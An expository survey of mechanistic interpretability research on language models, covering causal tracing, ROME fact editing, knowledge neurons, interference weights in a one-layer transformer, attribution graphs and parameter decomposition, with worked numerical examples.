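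The values can be read without running the model, because multiplying v_i by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. To interpret the keys, Geva and colleagues ran a 16-layer transformer with 65,536 of these units on its training text and collected the 25 passages that best matched each key.

Graduate students looked for patterns in the 25 passages for each of 160 randomly chosen keys, and they found at least one for every key. A pattern had to occur in only three of a key's passages, but the patterns together covered 65–80% of the passages. In lower layers the passages often ended with the same word, while in upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

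The values were less informative. Geva and colleagues compared each value's highest-scoring token with the word that came next in the key's best-matching passage. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10, and agreement reached only 3.5% in the upper layers. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but too low to make the top token a reliable guide to what a value represents. Some units were much clearer. One value's top token was "part", which was the next word in 92% of its key's 50 best-matching passages, including one that ended "owing in large". Agreement may be low in the lower layers because they do not use the same coordinates as the output, in which case the unembedding matrix is the wrong tool for interpreting them.

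*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared these units with the features found by sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to split activations into interpretable parts, and found the units nearly as interpretable. But a unit can be easy to interpret without holding a fact. Searching the values for those that promote "Paris" would not show which of them the Eiffel Tower activates. The model's answer may also depend on many units at once. In the model Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activated 10–50% of the units in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every unit in it.

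### Tracing the activations

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts by running GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves all its activations and the probability of "Paris".
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Eiffel Tower", which usually spoils the answer.
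3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter puts back the saved activation at one layer and position and lets the model compute the rest.

The indirect effect of that activation is

P(Paris, restored run) − P(Paris, corrupted run)

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject ("Tower"), recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Restoring the stream just before the answer also had a large effect, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from it.

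Meng and colleagues then restored an early state while keeping the later MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers lost its effect, but keeping the attention outputs corrupted instead caused no similar loss. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve properties of the subject at the subject's last token, and that attention in late layers copies the relevant property to the end of the sentence.

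Causal tracing is one form of activation patching, though *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) treats the two terms as synonyms. Instead of adding noise, one can replace the subject, for example by using "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome". If patching in an activation from the Eiffel Tower run changes this answer to "Paris", that activation was sufficient to carry the difference. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the technique to non-experts with this pair of sentences, adds that if the answer stays the same, the information was elsewhere. That does not always follow, because the patched activation may have carried only part of the information, or a later layer may have undone the patch, as happened in Othello-GPT.

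Results depend heavily on how the input is corrupted. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared noise with swapped subjects on 145 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect of the MLP layers peaked clearly around layer 16. With swapped subjects the peak was hardly visible, and the highest values under noise were two to five times as large. They suspect that noise gives the model inputs unlike any it was trained on and so disrupts its normal workings. The two methods also measure somewhat different things. If one famous European building is swapped for another, the model can still use what the two have in common, so the patch only has to supply what distinguishes them. Zhang and Nanda prefer swaps, but they do not claim that the peak under noise is spurious, and in some arithmetic tasks swaps gave the sharper peak.

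Patching one place at a time can also miss interactions. Suppose part A feeds a later part B, which normally copies A's output, and both output 0 in the original run. Suppose also that the model's answer depends partly on a × (b − a), where a and b are the two outputs. Patching A to 1 makes B equal 1 as well, so the product is 0. Patching B to 1 leaves A at 0, so the product is still 0. The effect appears only when A is set to 1 and B is held at 0, which makes the product −1. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, found no completely invisible interactions in three real language models. But in 171 of 185 runs, the interaction they predicted was over ten times as visible (measured by its mean square) when they patched both places at once. Missing an interaction may sometimes matter little in practice. For one well-studied pair of heads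 in GPT-2 small, changing the earlier head altered the later one's effect by a median of only 2.62%.

### Editing one fact

If a middle MLP layer really stores the fact, it should be possible to change the fact there. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They treat the whole vector of unit activations in an MLP layer as a single key k, which the output matrix W turns into a value Wk. Geva and colleagues, by contrast, give each unit its own key. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME proceeds as follows:

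1. It runs the model on the subject after each of 50 short random texts and averages the unit activations at "Tower". This gives the key k*.
2. It searches for an output v* that makes the model answer "Rome" and changes its completions of "The Eiffel Tower is a" as little as possible.
3. It replaces W with

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C records how large the unit activations are, and how they vary together, over a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the output changes by a fraction s of the change for the Eiffel Tower:

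s = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Suppose that keys have just two numbers, the first for being a landmark and the second for being the Eiffel Tower. Then k* is (1, 1) and another landmark is (1, 0). Without C, s would be 1/2, so half of the edit would also apply to the other landmark. Now suppose that over ordinary text the first number's average square is nine times the second's, and their product averages zero. With C, s is then (1/9) / (1/9 + 1), or 1/10. The formula puts most of the change into directions in which keys from ordinary text tend to be small.

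Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each meant to replace a true answer with a false one. They counted how often the new answer became more probable than the old one. They also counted how often the old answer stayed more probable for similar subjects where it was still correct. If the old answer was "Paris", for example, the Louvre could be one of those subjects.

| Method | New answer wins | New answer wins on paraphrases | Old answer wins for similar subjects |
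|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Further training of one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Editing a few "knowledge neurons" | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method that did well in all three columns. It worked best at the last token of the subject, and its success on paraphrases peaked at layer 18, close to where the effects in tracing were largest. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

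The formula can fail badly when the number it divides by is close to zero. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) used ROME to make GPT-2 XL complete "China is located on the continent of" with "Antarctica". This edit increased the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, about fiftyfold. The problem occurs when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, and a corrected version of ROME avoids it.

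### Where edits work

Meng and colleagues compared tracing and editing on averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared them fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. ROME normally edits layer 6 of this model, but tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Edits at layer 6 tended to work slightly worse for facts with a larger tracing effect there (correlation −0.13), although they should have worked better if the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it. In most other layers, the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

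Edits were on average over 96% successful at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they measured success on paraphrases and neighbouring facts. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, a task that closely resembles causal tracing. Across all these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation in success.

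For example, suppose that "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers and that "Rome" always has a logit of 3. Layers 1 and 2 each add 2 to the logit of "Paris" when the input mentions the Eiffel Tower, and layer 3 adds nothing.

| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 3 | 73% |
| Corrupted | 0 | 3 | 5% |
| Corrupted, layer 1 output restored | 2 | 3 | 27% |
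| Corrupted, layers 1 and 2 restored | 4 | 3 | 73% |
| Corrupted, layer 3 output restored | 0 | 3 | 5% |
| Clean, layer 3 edited to add 3 to "Rome" | 4 | 6 | 12% |

Editing layer 3 changes the answer even though tracing correctly finds nothing there, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Hase and colleagues suggest something similar: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They take tracing to show where a run carries information about a fact, which can differ from where an edit can override it. They still credit tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

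Tracing gives similar results in several newer models, but it does not always predict the best layers to edit. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced facts in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In all four, early to middle MLP layers had a large effect at the last token of the subject. For LLaDA and Dream, Park and Jo also set the MLP outputs in ten neighbouring layers to zero, and the layers that mattered most were nearly the same as in tracing. But tracing predicted the best layers to edit much better in LLaDA (a rank correlation of 0.98) than in Dream (0.33), where edits worked over a much wider range of layers. Park and Jo therefore chose the layers to edit by trying them all.

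Benz and colleagues found that even the traced location of one fact depends on the wording. In GPT-2 XL, the effect for the Eiffel Tower was largest at these layers:

| Prompt | Layer |
|---|---|
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

They also traced how an edited fact reaches the output by applying the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer. For "Elon Musk was born in", the unedited model's top token became "South" (as in "South Africa") only at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" was the top token from layer 24. This is a single example, but it suggests that the edit did not simply replace one stored birthplace with another. ROME chooses v* to produce the desired answer, and the method does not require the model to reach that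 answer in the usual way.

### Knowledge neurons

A stronger claim about location is that a fact depends on two to five MLP neurons, which researchers can find by measuring how sensitive the answer is to each one. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied this method to grammar in BERT. It picked out one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Switching off the second neuron made plural words such as "several" less likely before a noun. It also affected "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns but is not itself a plural word. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neurons reflect which words tend to occur together.

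Switching off these neurons changed the model's probabilities but reversed at most 5.2% of its choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word. In earlier tests on facts, editing knowledge neurons produced the desired answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and the data.

Niu and colleagues also questioned whether ROME changes facts. After they edited GPT-2 XL to give Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After they edited it to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They argue that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", not knowledge.

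Meng and colleagues had already noted that their edits work in only one direction, and proposed that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the reverse statement. If so, the Ottawa result is not evidence against localization, because the edit changed only one of two stored associations. Separate associations for "toothache" and "tooth pain" could explain the toothache result in the same way. But what the model stores would then be tied to particular words, which is much of what Niu and colleagues claim. This would also explain why ROME did so well on paraphrases, because, as Hase and colleagues point out, those paraphrases always kept the exact wording of the subject.

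Grammar seems to be as localized as facts, which weakens the idea that models have a special store for facts, although facts may still be localized. Niu and colleagues think the same mechanism may handle both grammar and facts. They reject Hase and colleagues' suggestion that understanding a model's mechanisms may not help us change its behaviour. In their view, researchers have looked too narrowly at MLP layers and should study the whole circuit, including attention.

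### Whether a fact has a location

Some researchers still think that facts are localized. David Bau co-wrote the ROME paper, and the course notes in his lab's *Are Concepts Different from Words?* use the Eiffel Tower to illustrate the claim that factual knowledge has "a discernible address inside the network". The best evidence for this is that tracing finds roughly the same region in models trained in quite different ways. But the region is large. *Moir* (2026), which proposes a new editing method, traced facts in six versions of recent models and chose seven neighbouring layers to edit in each. It describes factual storage as highly localized, but also warns that these weights do not store facts in isolation.

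ROME edits only one layer, but its update generally changes every entry of that layer's matrix W, about 10 million entries in GPT-2 XL. The model also uses those entries for all the other facts that pass through the layer. So a fact could be stored in a particular layer and still have no weights of its own, as Ramsey and colleagues argued in 1990 about their much smaller network.

The hundreds of units active on a typical input and the weak effects of editing a few neurons are some evidence that facts are distributed. Results from the diffusion models also give this view some support. Among facts that the models recalled equally well, the largest tracing effect in LLaDA was only 18–57% of that in Llama 3, which Park and Jo interpret as a sign that LLaDA spreads recall over more layers and positions. But this evidence doesn't require facts to be spread evenly over the whole model, and zeroing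 the MLP outputs in the traced region does more damage than zeroing them elsewhere.

There may be no single answer to where a model stores a fact. In the three-layer example, the fact comes from layers 1 and 2, but editing any layer can change the output. Researchers should study the first two layers to learn how the unedited model reaches "Paris", but if they only want it to say "Rome", they can edit whichever layer causes the fewest side effects.

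## Every connection of a one-layer language model

Each matrix entry that ROME changes links a neuron to a dimension of the residual stream, and usually neither represents anything in particular. Turner, Wu and Batson (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026) rewrote a small transformer so that every connection links things a reader can look up, such as a token and a logit, and then measured how much these connections matter.

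The model has one layer, with a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and 1,024 ReLU neurons. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and it reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. It has about 2.9 million weights and was trained on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. It has no normalization, which avoids the division that complicates the analysis of most attention heads.

### Replacing the MLP layer

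Because the MLP layer is nonlinear and its neurons are hard to interpret, Turner and colleagues replaced it with a transcoder, an auxiliary network that predicts the layer's output y from its input x:

a = JumpReLU(W_enc x + b)

ŷ = W_dec a

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise turns it into zero. Each entry of a is the activation of one feature. The feature's encoder vector, a row of W_enc, determines which inputs activate it, and its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, is what it adds to the stream. Training minimises

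‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ_i a_i ‖d_i‖

where d_i is the decoder vector of feature i. The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises activity, so only a few features are active on any input. Turner and colleagues trained 4,096 features on about 1.6 billion samples of the model's activations. The connections between features can then be calculated from weights alone, but finding the features took a great many runs.

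A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations at one point in a model, whereas a transcoder goes from one side of the MLP layer to the other. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used this to split the direct influence of a feature s on a feature t in a later layer into two factors:

a_s × (d_s · e_t)

The virtual weight between s and t is the dot product of s's decoder vector d_s and t's encoder vector e_t. Unlike the activation a_s, it does not depend on the input. If d_s is (2, 1) and e_t is (1, −1), the virtual weight is 1, so when a_s is 3, s adds 3 to the input of t.

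The transcoder's predictions are imperfect. Turner and colleagues add the prediction error back at every token, so their rewritten model gives the same outputs as the original, but this correction isn't part of any virtual weight.

### From 2.9 million weights to 331 million

The rewritten model has 5,120 possible inputs, one for each token and one for each position in the text. Let W_E hold the vectors for all of them. Every virtual weight is then an entry in one of these products:

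| Connection | Product of matrices | Number of virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to logit | W_U W_E | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature | W_enc W_E | 21.0 million |
| Feature to logit | W_U W_dec | 16.8 million |
| Input to logit through a head | W_U W_O W_V W_E, for each head | 83.9 million |
| Input to feature through a head | W_enc W_O W_V W_E, for each head | 83.9 million |
| Input to input (attention scores) | W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E, for each head | 104.9 million |

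The total is 331 million entries, over a hundred times the number of weights in the original model. Every entry follows from the original model's 2.9 million weights and the transcoder, so training couldn't set the entries one by one. For example, the 16.8 million direct connections from tokens to logits come from two matrices with a total of 2.1 million entries. Adjusting the vector for "IN" to make "E" more likely to follow will generally also change the scores of thousands of other tokens.

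Olah and colleagues explain the problem using a toy model in which five features share two dimensions. Suppose each feature should activate only its own output. Five of the model's 25 virtual weights, those of size 1, are needed for this. The other twenty, ten of 0.31 and ten of −0.81, exist only because five directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other. A reader who didn't know the model's purpose might think these twenty weights were part of how it works.

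Such connections are called interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, Olah and colleagues could tell them apart from the intended connections by training a second copy from different random starting weights. The intended connections were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. The researchers also built a toy model in which the two groups overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would not have separated them. The overlap resembled what they had seen in a real language model.

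### "IN" and "utions"

The training text contains some paper titles in capitals, including the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the name of a neurotransmitter. After "ACETYLCHOLIN", the current token is "IN" and the next should be "E". The logits are the sum of three contributions: the direct path from the current token and position, the attention heads, and the MLP layer. None of the three gives "E" its highest score. The direct path most favours "Mrs", attention "ely" and the MLP layer "ATION". With made-up numbers, "E" can still win like this:

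| Next token | Direct path | Attention | MLP layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Mrs | 5 | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| ely | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| ATION | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

In the direct path, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" goes to "utions", the end of words such as "institutions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight has any effect, it takes probability away from the correct next token.

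This path runs from a token to a logit, neither of which needs interpretation, and it involves no transcoder that could explain a strange connection. This makes "utions" unusually good evidence that a trained transformer contains interference weights.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured two quantities to find such weights systematically. A weight's effectiveness is how far removing it would shift the model's output probabilities, on average over text. Its helpfulness is how much removing it would raise the loss. The loss at each position, measured in nats, is −ln of the probability the model gives to the actual next token.

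For a weight w that leads to the logit of token j, let s be the strength of the source (1 if the source is a token that is present) and p the probability the model gives to j. Effectiveness is the average of

½ p(1 − p)(sw)²

and helpfulness is the average of

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))), plus sw if j is the actual next token

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the weight from "IN" to "utions" is twice as large as the weight from "IN" to "E". At positions where the current token is "IN", the averages could be:

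| | "IN" to "utions" | "IN" to "E" |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 1 |
| Probability the model gives to the target | 0.01% | 20% |
| How often the target comes next | never | 20% of the time |
| Effectiveness | 0.0002 | 0.08 |
| Helpfulness | −0.00009 | 0.065 |

The smaller weight has 400 times the effect of the larger one, because the larger one changes the score of a token that the model has almost ruled out. The smaller weight is also the only helpful one of the two, although removing it would raise the loss by 0.86 where "E" comes next and lower it by 0.14 everywhere else. Most weights also help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of text to find out which effect is larger.

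Only w comes from multiplying matrices. The other terms in each formula depend on which tokens occur, what the model predicts and which token comes next. Turner and colleagues calculated effectiveness for all 331 million weights over about 537 million tokens. Calculating helpfulness takes a lot of compute for weights that do not lead directly to a logit, so they estimated it for samples of weights, using up to a billion tokens. They could not have calculated either quantity by editing the original model, because no change to its matrices removes exactly one virtual weight.

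In the real model, the weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moves "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often than "E" does. The other top tokens are also plausible continuations in capitals.

### When the largest weights can be trusted

Large virtual weights are sometimes helpful, as with one transcoder feature that responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights raise the logits of the Chinese full stop and of the fragments of character codes that begin Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights lower the logits of tokens such as "European". Sorting by effectiveness barely changes the list.

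Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights connect it to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moves these down the list, but doesn't produce a clean list because some of the feature's harmful weights are also quite effective.

A third feature is active on line breaks in blocks of program code. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, but those that arrive directly and those that arrive through attention almost cancel, so position has little net effect. The direct weight from the line-break token is small, and those from spaces and tabs are strongly negative. Turner and colleagues worked out the mechanism by examining the feature's inputs in 271 passages. Attention brings in similar evidence of code at line breaks and at other blank tokens, and the feature activates only at line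 breaks mostly because the negative weights suppress it at the other blank tokens.

### What pruning leaves

Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights from least to most effective and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss is 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for giving every token equal probability.

| Share removed | Virtual weights left | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
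| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Removing 85% of the connections undid little more than 1% of what the model gained from training. Removing those with the smallest weights first, instead of those with the least effect, did much more damage. But when only 1% of the connections remained, about as many as the original model has, the predictions were much worse.

A better measure than effectiveness probably would not allow more pruning, because many of the connections are helpful. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, about 13% had no effect and the rest were harmful. Many of these averages are close to zero and could be noise, but even after allowing for that, tens of percent of the weights were helpful, which in a model of this size means tens of millions of connections to read.

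The count exaggerates the problem somewhat, because most of the benefit comes from few weights. In the sample, the total benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm of the others, and the weights with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.4% of the virtual weights would preserve 90% of the benefit, and keeping 13.6% would preserve 99%. Even 2.4% is about 8 million weights, nearly three times as many as in the original. The estimate assumes that the effects of removing weights separately add up, which they may not.

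They suspect that the choice of units causes this density. Suppose the model has learned that tokens that end a word often precede tokens that begin one. With 1,000 tokens of one kind and 2,000 of the other, this rule takes up two million virtual weights, all of them helpful. If the units were groups of tokens, the rule would be one connection. Other researchers split the weights into components or train models that have few weights from the start.

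Transcoder features may not be the best units either. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 transcoders for larger language models. In the later layers, around half of all feature activity came from features that closely matched a single neuron of the original model. The remaining features varied more between training runs and poorly matched how the MLP layer responds to small changes in its input. Some virtual weights may therefore reflect a particular transcoder more than the model. It isn't clear how far this applies to the one-layer model, whose neurons are of a simpler type, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that several of their features respond to unrelated things.

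### Graphs for single prompts

Researchers at Anthropic had met the same problem in larger models and largely avoided it by explaining one prompt at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, studied an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. To explain a prediction, they construct an attribution graph:

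1. They run the model on the prompt and record which features are active.
2. They fix the attention shares and normalization factors at their values from that run, and add back whatever the transcoder failed to predict.
3. They draw an edge from each active feature to the later features and logits it affects. The edge's strength is the feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection, including routes through attention heads.
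4. They remove the nodes and edges that contribute least to the prediction.

For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph shows two main routes to "basketball". One starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and makes the names of sports in general more likely. The other starts from features for Michael Jordan and makes "basketball" more likely and "football" less likely. Suppressing the features at the start of either route greatly changed the prediction but had less effect on the other route, which is consistent with the two working in parallel.

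An attribution graph contains little interference because an inactive feature has an activation of zero, so even its largest virtual weight contributes nothing. In the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, about 88 of ten million features are active at a typical token. The other features could form tens of trillions of pairs, none of which matter for that prompt. Olah and colleagues say the primary motivation for attribution graphs was to avoid interference weights.

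A graph describes only one run and takes the attention pattern as given. If a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It does not show that an induction head attended to that word because the word before it was "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues could explain this kind of attention from the weights of their two-layer models.

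Ameisen and colleagues also tried to read the virtual weights directly. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest connections made no sense. The list improved when they multiplied each virtual weight from feature i to feature j by

E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

This is the average activation of i, counting each position in proportion to how active j is there. If the two features are never active together, the result is zero and the connection drops out. The same happens if i always turns j off, so the formula can discard a connection because it is effective. It can also rank a tiny weight highly because its two features are often active together.

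Connections in Haiku were easier to interpret when the researchers looked only at addition. Most connections made sense when they kept only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feeds into features for sums ending in 5. These connections apply to every sum, so they cover more than a graph for 36 + 59 alone, but choosing the features required running the model on the sums.

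### Static connections that reappear in a run

If large virtual weights are sometimes meaningful, one could propose explanations from the weights and run the model only to check them. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced WeightLens, a method that does this for transcoder features. WeightLens looks for tokens and earlier features whose connections to a given feature are far larger than the rest, and lists tokens that should activate the feature. It then runs the model on each token by itself and keeps the tokens that activate the feature.

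One feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, responds to the word "all". Its strongest direct connections to token embeddings are to "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activate it. Its strongest connections to earlier features are more informative. Two of them, to features in layers 16 and 18, also appear in the attribution graph for "The team completed all". The layer-18 feature has strong direct connections to "All", "all" and "ALL", so one can trace a path through the weights from the word to the layer-20 feature.

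The agreement is only partial. In the graph, the embedding of "all" contributes most to the layer-20 feature (8.91), slightly more than the layer-18 feature does (8.03), yet "all" was not among the top tokens in the static list. This may be because graph edges include routes through attention heads, which the static product leaves out. Golimblevskaia and colleagues present this as a single example and do not claim that the two connections matter in every sentence containing "all".

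The method found some confirmed tokens for 58.8% of all features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. It did worst on features that depend on context, which are common in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama. Testing tokens one at a time can also reject a connection that matters. One Gemma feature that responds to Python code for drawing charts has a strong connection from an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted". Neither word alone activates the chart feature, so the test discards both, but the connection may well contribute when the words appear in code.

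## A language model split into parts

A transcoder makes the connections of an MLP layer easier to label, but it is a different network from the layer it imitates. Parameter decomposition keeps the original architecture and splits its weights into a sum of simpler pieces, called parameter components. The goal is a split in which the network needs only a few components for any one input.

The simplest kind of piece is a rank-one matrix, which combines two vectors. It measures how far the input x points along a vector V and outputs that amount of another vector, U:

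P x = U (V · x)

For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (4, −2) is the sum of two such pieces. The first has V = (1, 1) and U = (2, 1), so its rows are (2, 2) and (1, 1). The second has V = (1, −1) and U = (1, 3), so its rows are (1, −1) and (3, −3). On the input (1, 1), the first piece outputs (4, 2) and the second outputs zero. On (1, −1), the first outputs zero and the second outputs (2, 6). For each of these inputs, one piece produces the whole output, even though both pieces contribute to every entry of the matrix.

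### Four requirements

In general, a matrix becomes

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Since one can split any matrix in infinitely many ways, researchers look for a split that meets four requirements:

1. The pieces add up to the original weights.
2. The network needs as few pieces as possible on any one input.
3. Removing the other pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output the same.
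4. Each piece is as simple as possible.

The fourth requirement prevents someone from calling the whole network a single piece. The third rules out a split that works as a lookup table. In this split, each training input has its own piece, which gives the right output on that input and is declared unneeded on all the others. One last piece makes the total equal the original weights. Each input needs only one piece, but someone could make this split without examining the network's weights. It fails the third requirement because leaving in some of the pieces for other inputs would spoil the output.

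### From gradients to random removal

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters to the output. It keeps the k components with the highest estimates and trains them so that together they reproduce the network's output. A penalty on the rank of their matrices keeps the components simple.

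*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three problems with this approach. Every component is as large as the whole network, so a hundred components take a hundred times the memory. The researcher has to choose k in advance, although nobody knows how many components a real network uses. Gradients also often poorly predict the effect of removing a component.

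Their stochastic version uses rank-one pieces, which take far less memory, and replaces both k and the gradient estimates with a learned function. For each piece and input, this function predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that one can remove the piece without changing the output, and 1 means that one can't remove any of it. To test the predictions, the method multiplies each piece by

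m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 0 keeps a random share of its strength, while a piece with g = 1 stays whole. Training adjusts the pieces and the function together so that the output stays close to the original, and a penalty on g pushes the function to declare as many pieces as possible removable.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. For the toy model that stores five features in two dimensions, they allowed 20 pieces. The method used five, one for each feature, and their directions and sizes were almost exactly right. The older, attribution-based version had made the pieces about 10% too small. In another network, 50 neurons compute 100 simple functions. The older version had split the matrix after the neurons into about 100 pieces, one per function. The new one found 50 pieces that the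 network uses together on almost every input, so they amount to one indivisible block. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier split was wrong because k was badly chosen. The method can therefore also indicate that part of a network does not divide.

### Removing the worst combination

Random removal can miss serious faults. For example, suppose a decomposition of the small matrix contains the two original pieces and a hundred tiny extra ones, all marked as unneeded. On the input (1, 1), fifty of the extras each add 0.02 to the first output number and the other fifty each subtract 0.02. The extras cancel, so the pieces still sum to the original matrix.

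| What one removes on the input (1, 1) | First output number |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 |
| The second piece and all the extras | 4 |
| A random share of each extra | Usually between 3.9 and 4.1 |
| The fifty extras that subtract | 5 |
| The fifty extras that add | 3 |

The average squared error is 0.0033 with random removal and 1 with the worst removal, 300 times as large. Random sampling would practically never find the worst case, which requires removing nearly all the extras of one sign and nearly none of the other.

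When Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues trained decompositions of language models with only random removals, some combination of supposedly harmless removals still made the output worse than random guessing. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), they therefore added an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the removals that change the output most. Training then has to find pieces that withstand both these removals and random ones.

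The same arithmetic shows why complete robustness is too strict a requirement. In a network with superposition, unused pieces add small errors of both signs, like the interference weights in the one-layer model, and these normally cancel. An adversary that can choose which pieces to remove for each input could keep only the positive errors. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they make the adversary use the same removals for a whole batch of texts, so it has to exploit systematic faults.

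They also added a penalty for pieces that do two unrelated jobs. Suppose a piece matters at 500 positions in a batch of text, half of them for one job and half for the other. Splitting it into two pieces that matter at 250 positions each leaves the total number of uses at 500, so the older penalty doesn't favor the split. The new term multiplies each piece's number of uses, n, by log₂(1 + n). It is about 4,484 for the single piece and 3,986 for the two together, so splitting the piece lowers the penalty.

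### A four-layer model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer transformer with six attention heads per layer and 67 million weights, which they had trained on English text and code. They split all 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million weights, but not the embeddings. They allowed the method up to 38,912 pieces. It used 9,972 of these to any appreciable extent, and an average of 205 at each position in a text.

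One can judge how much of the model the pieces capture by comparing the losses that different sets of pieces give. The last column shows what fraction of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Pieces in the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces and random shares of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
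| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

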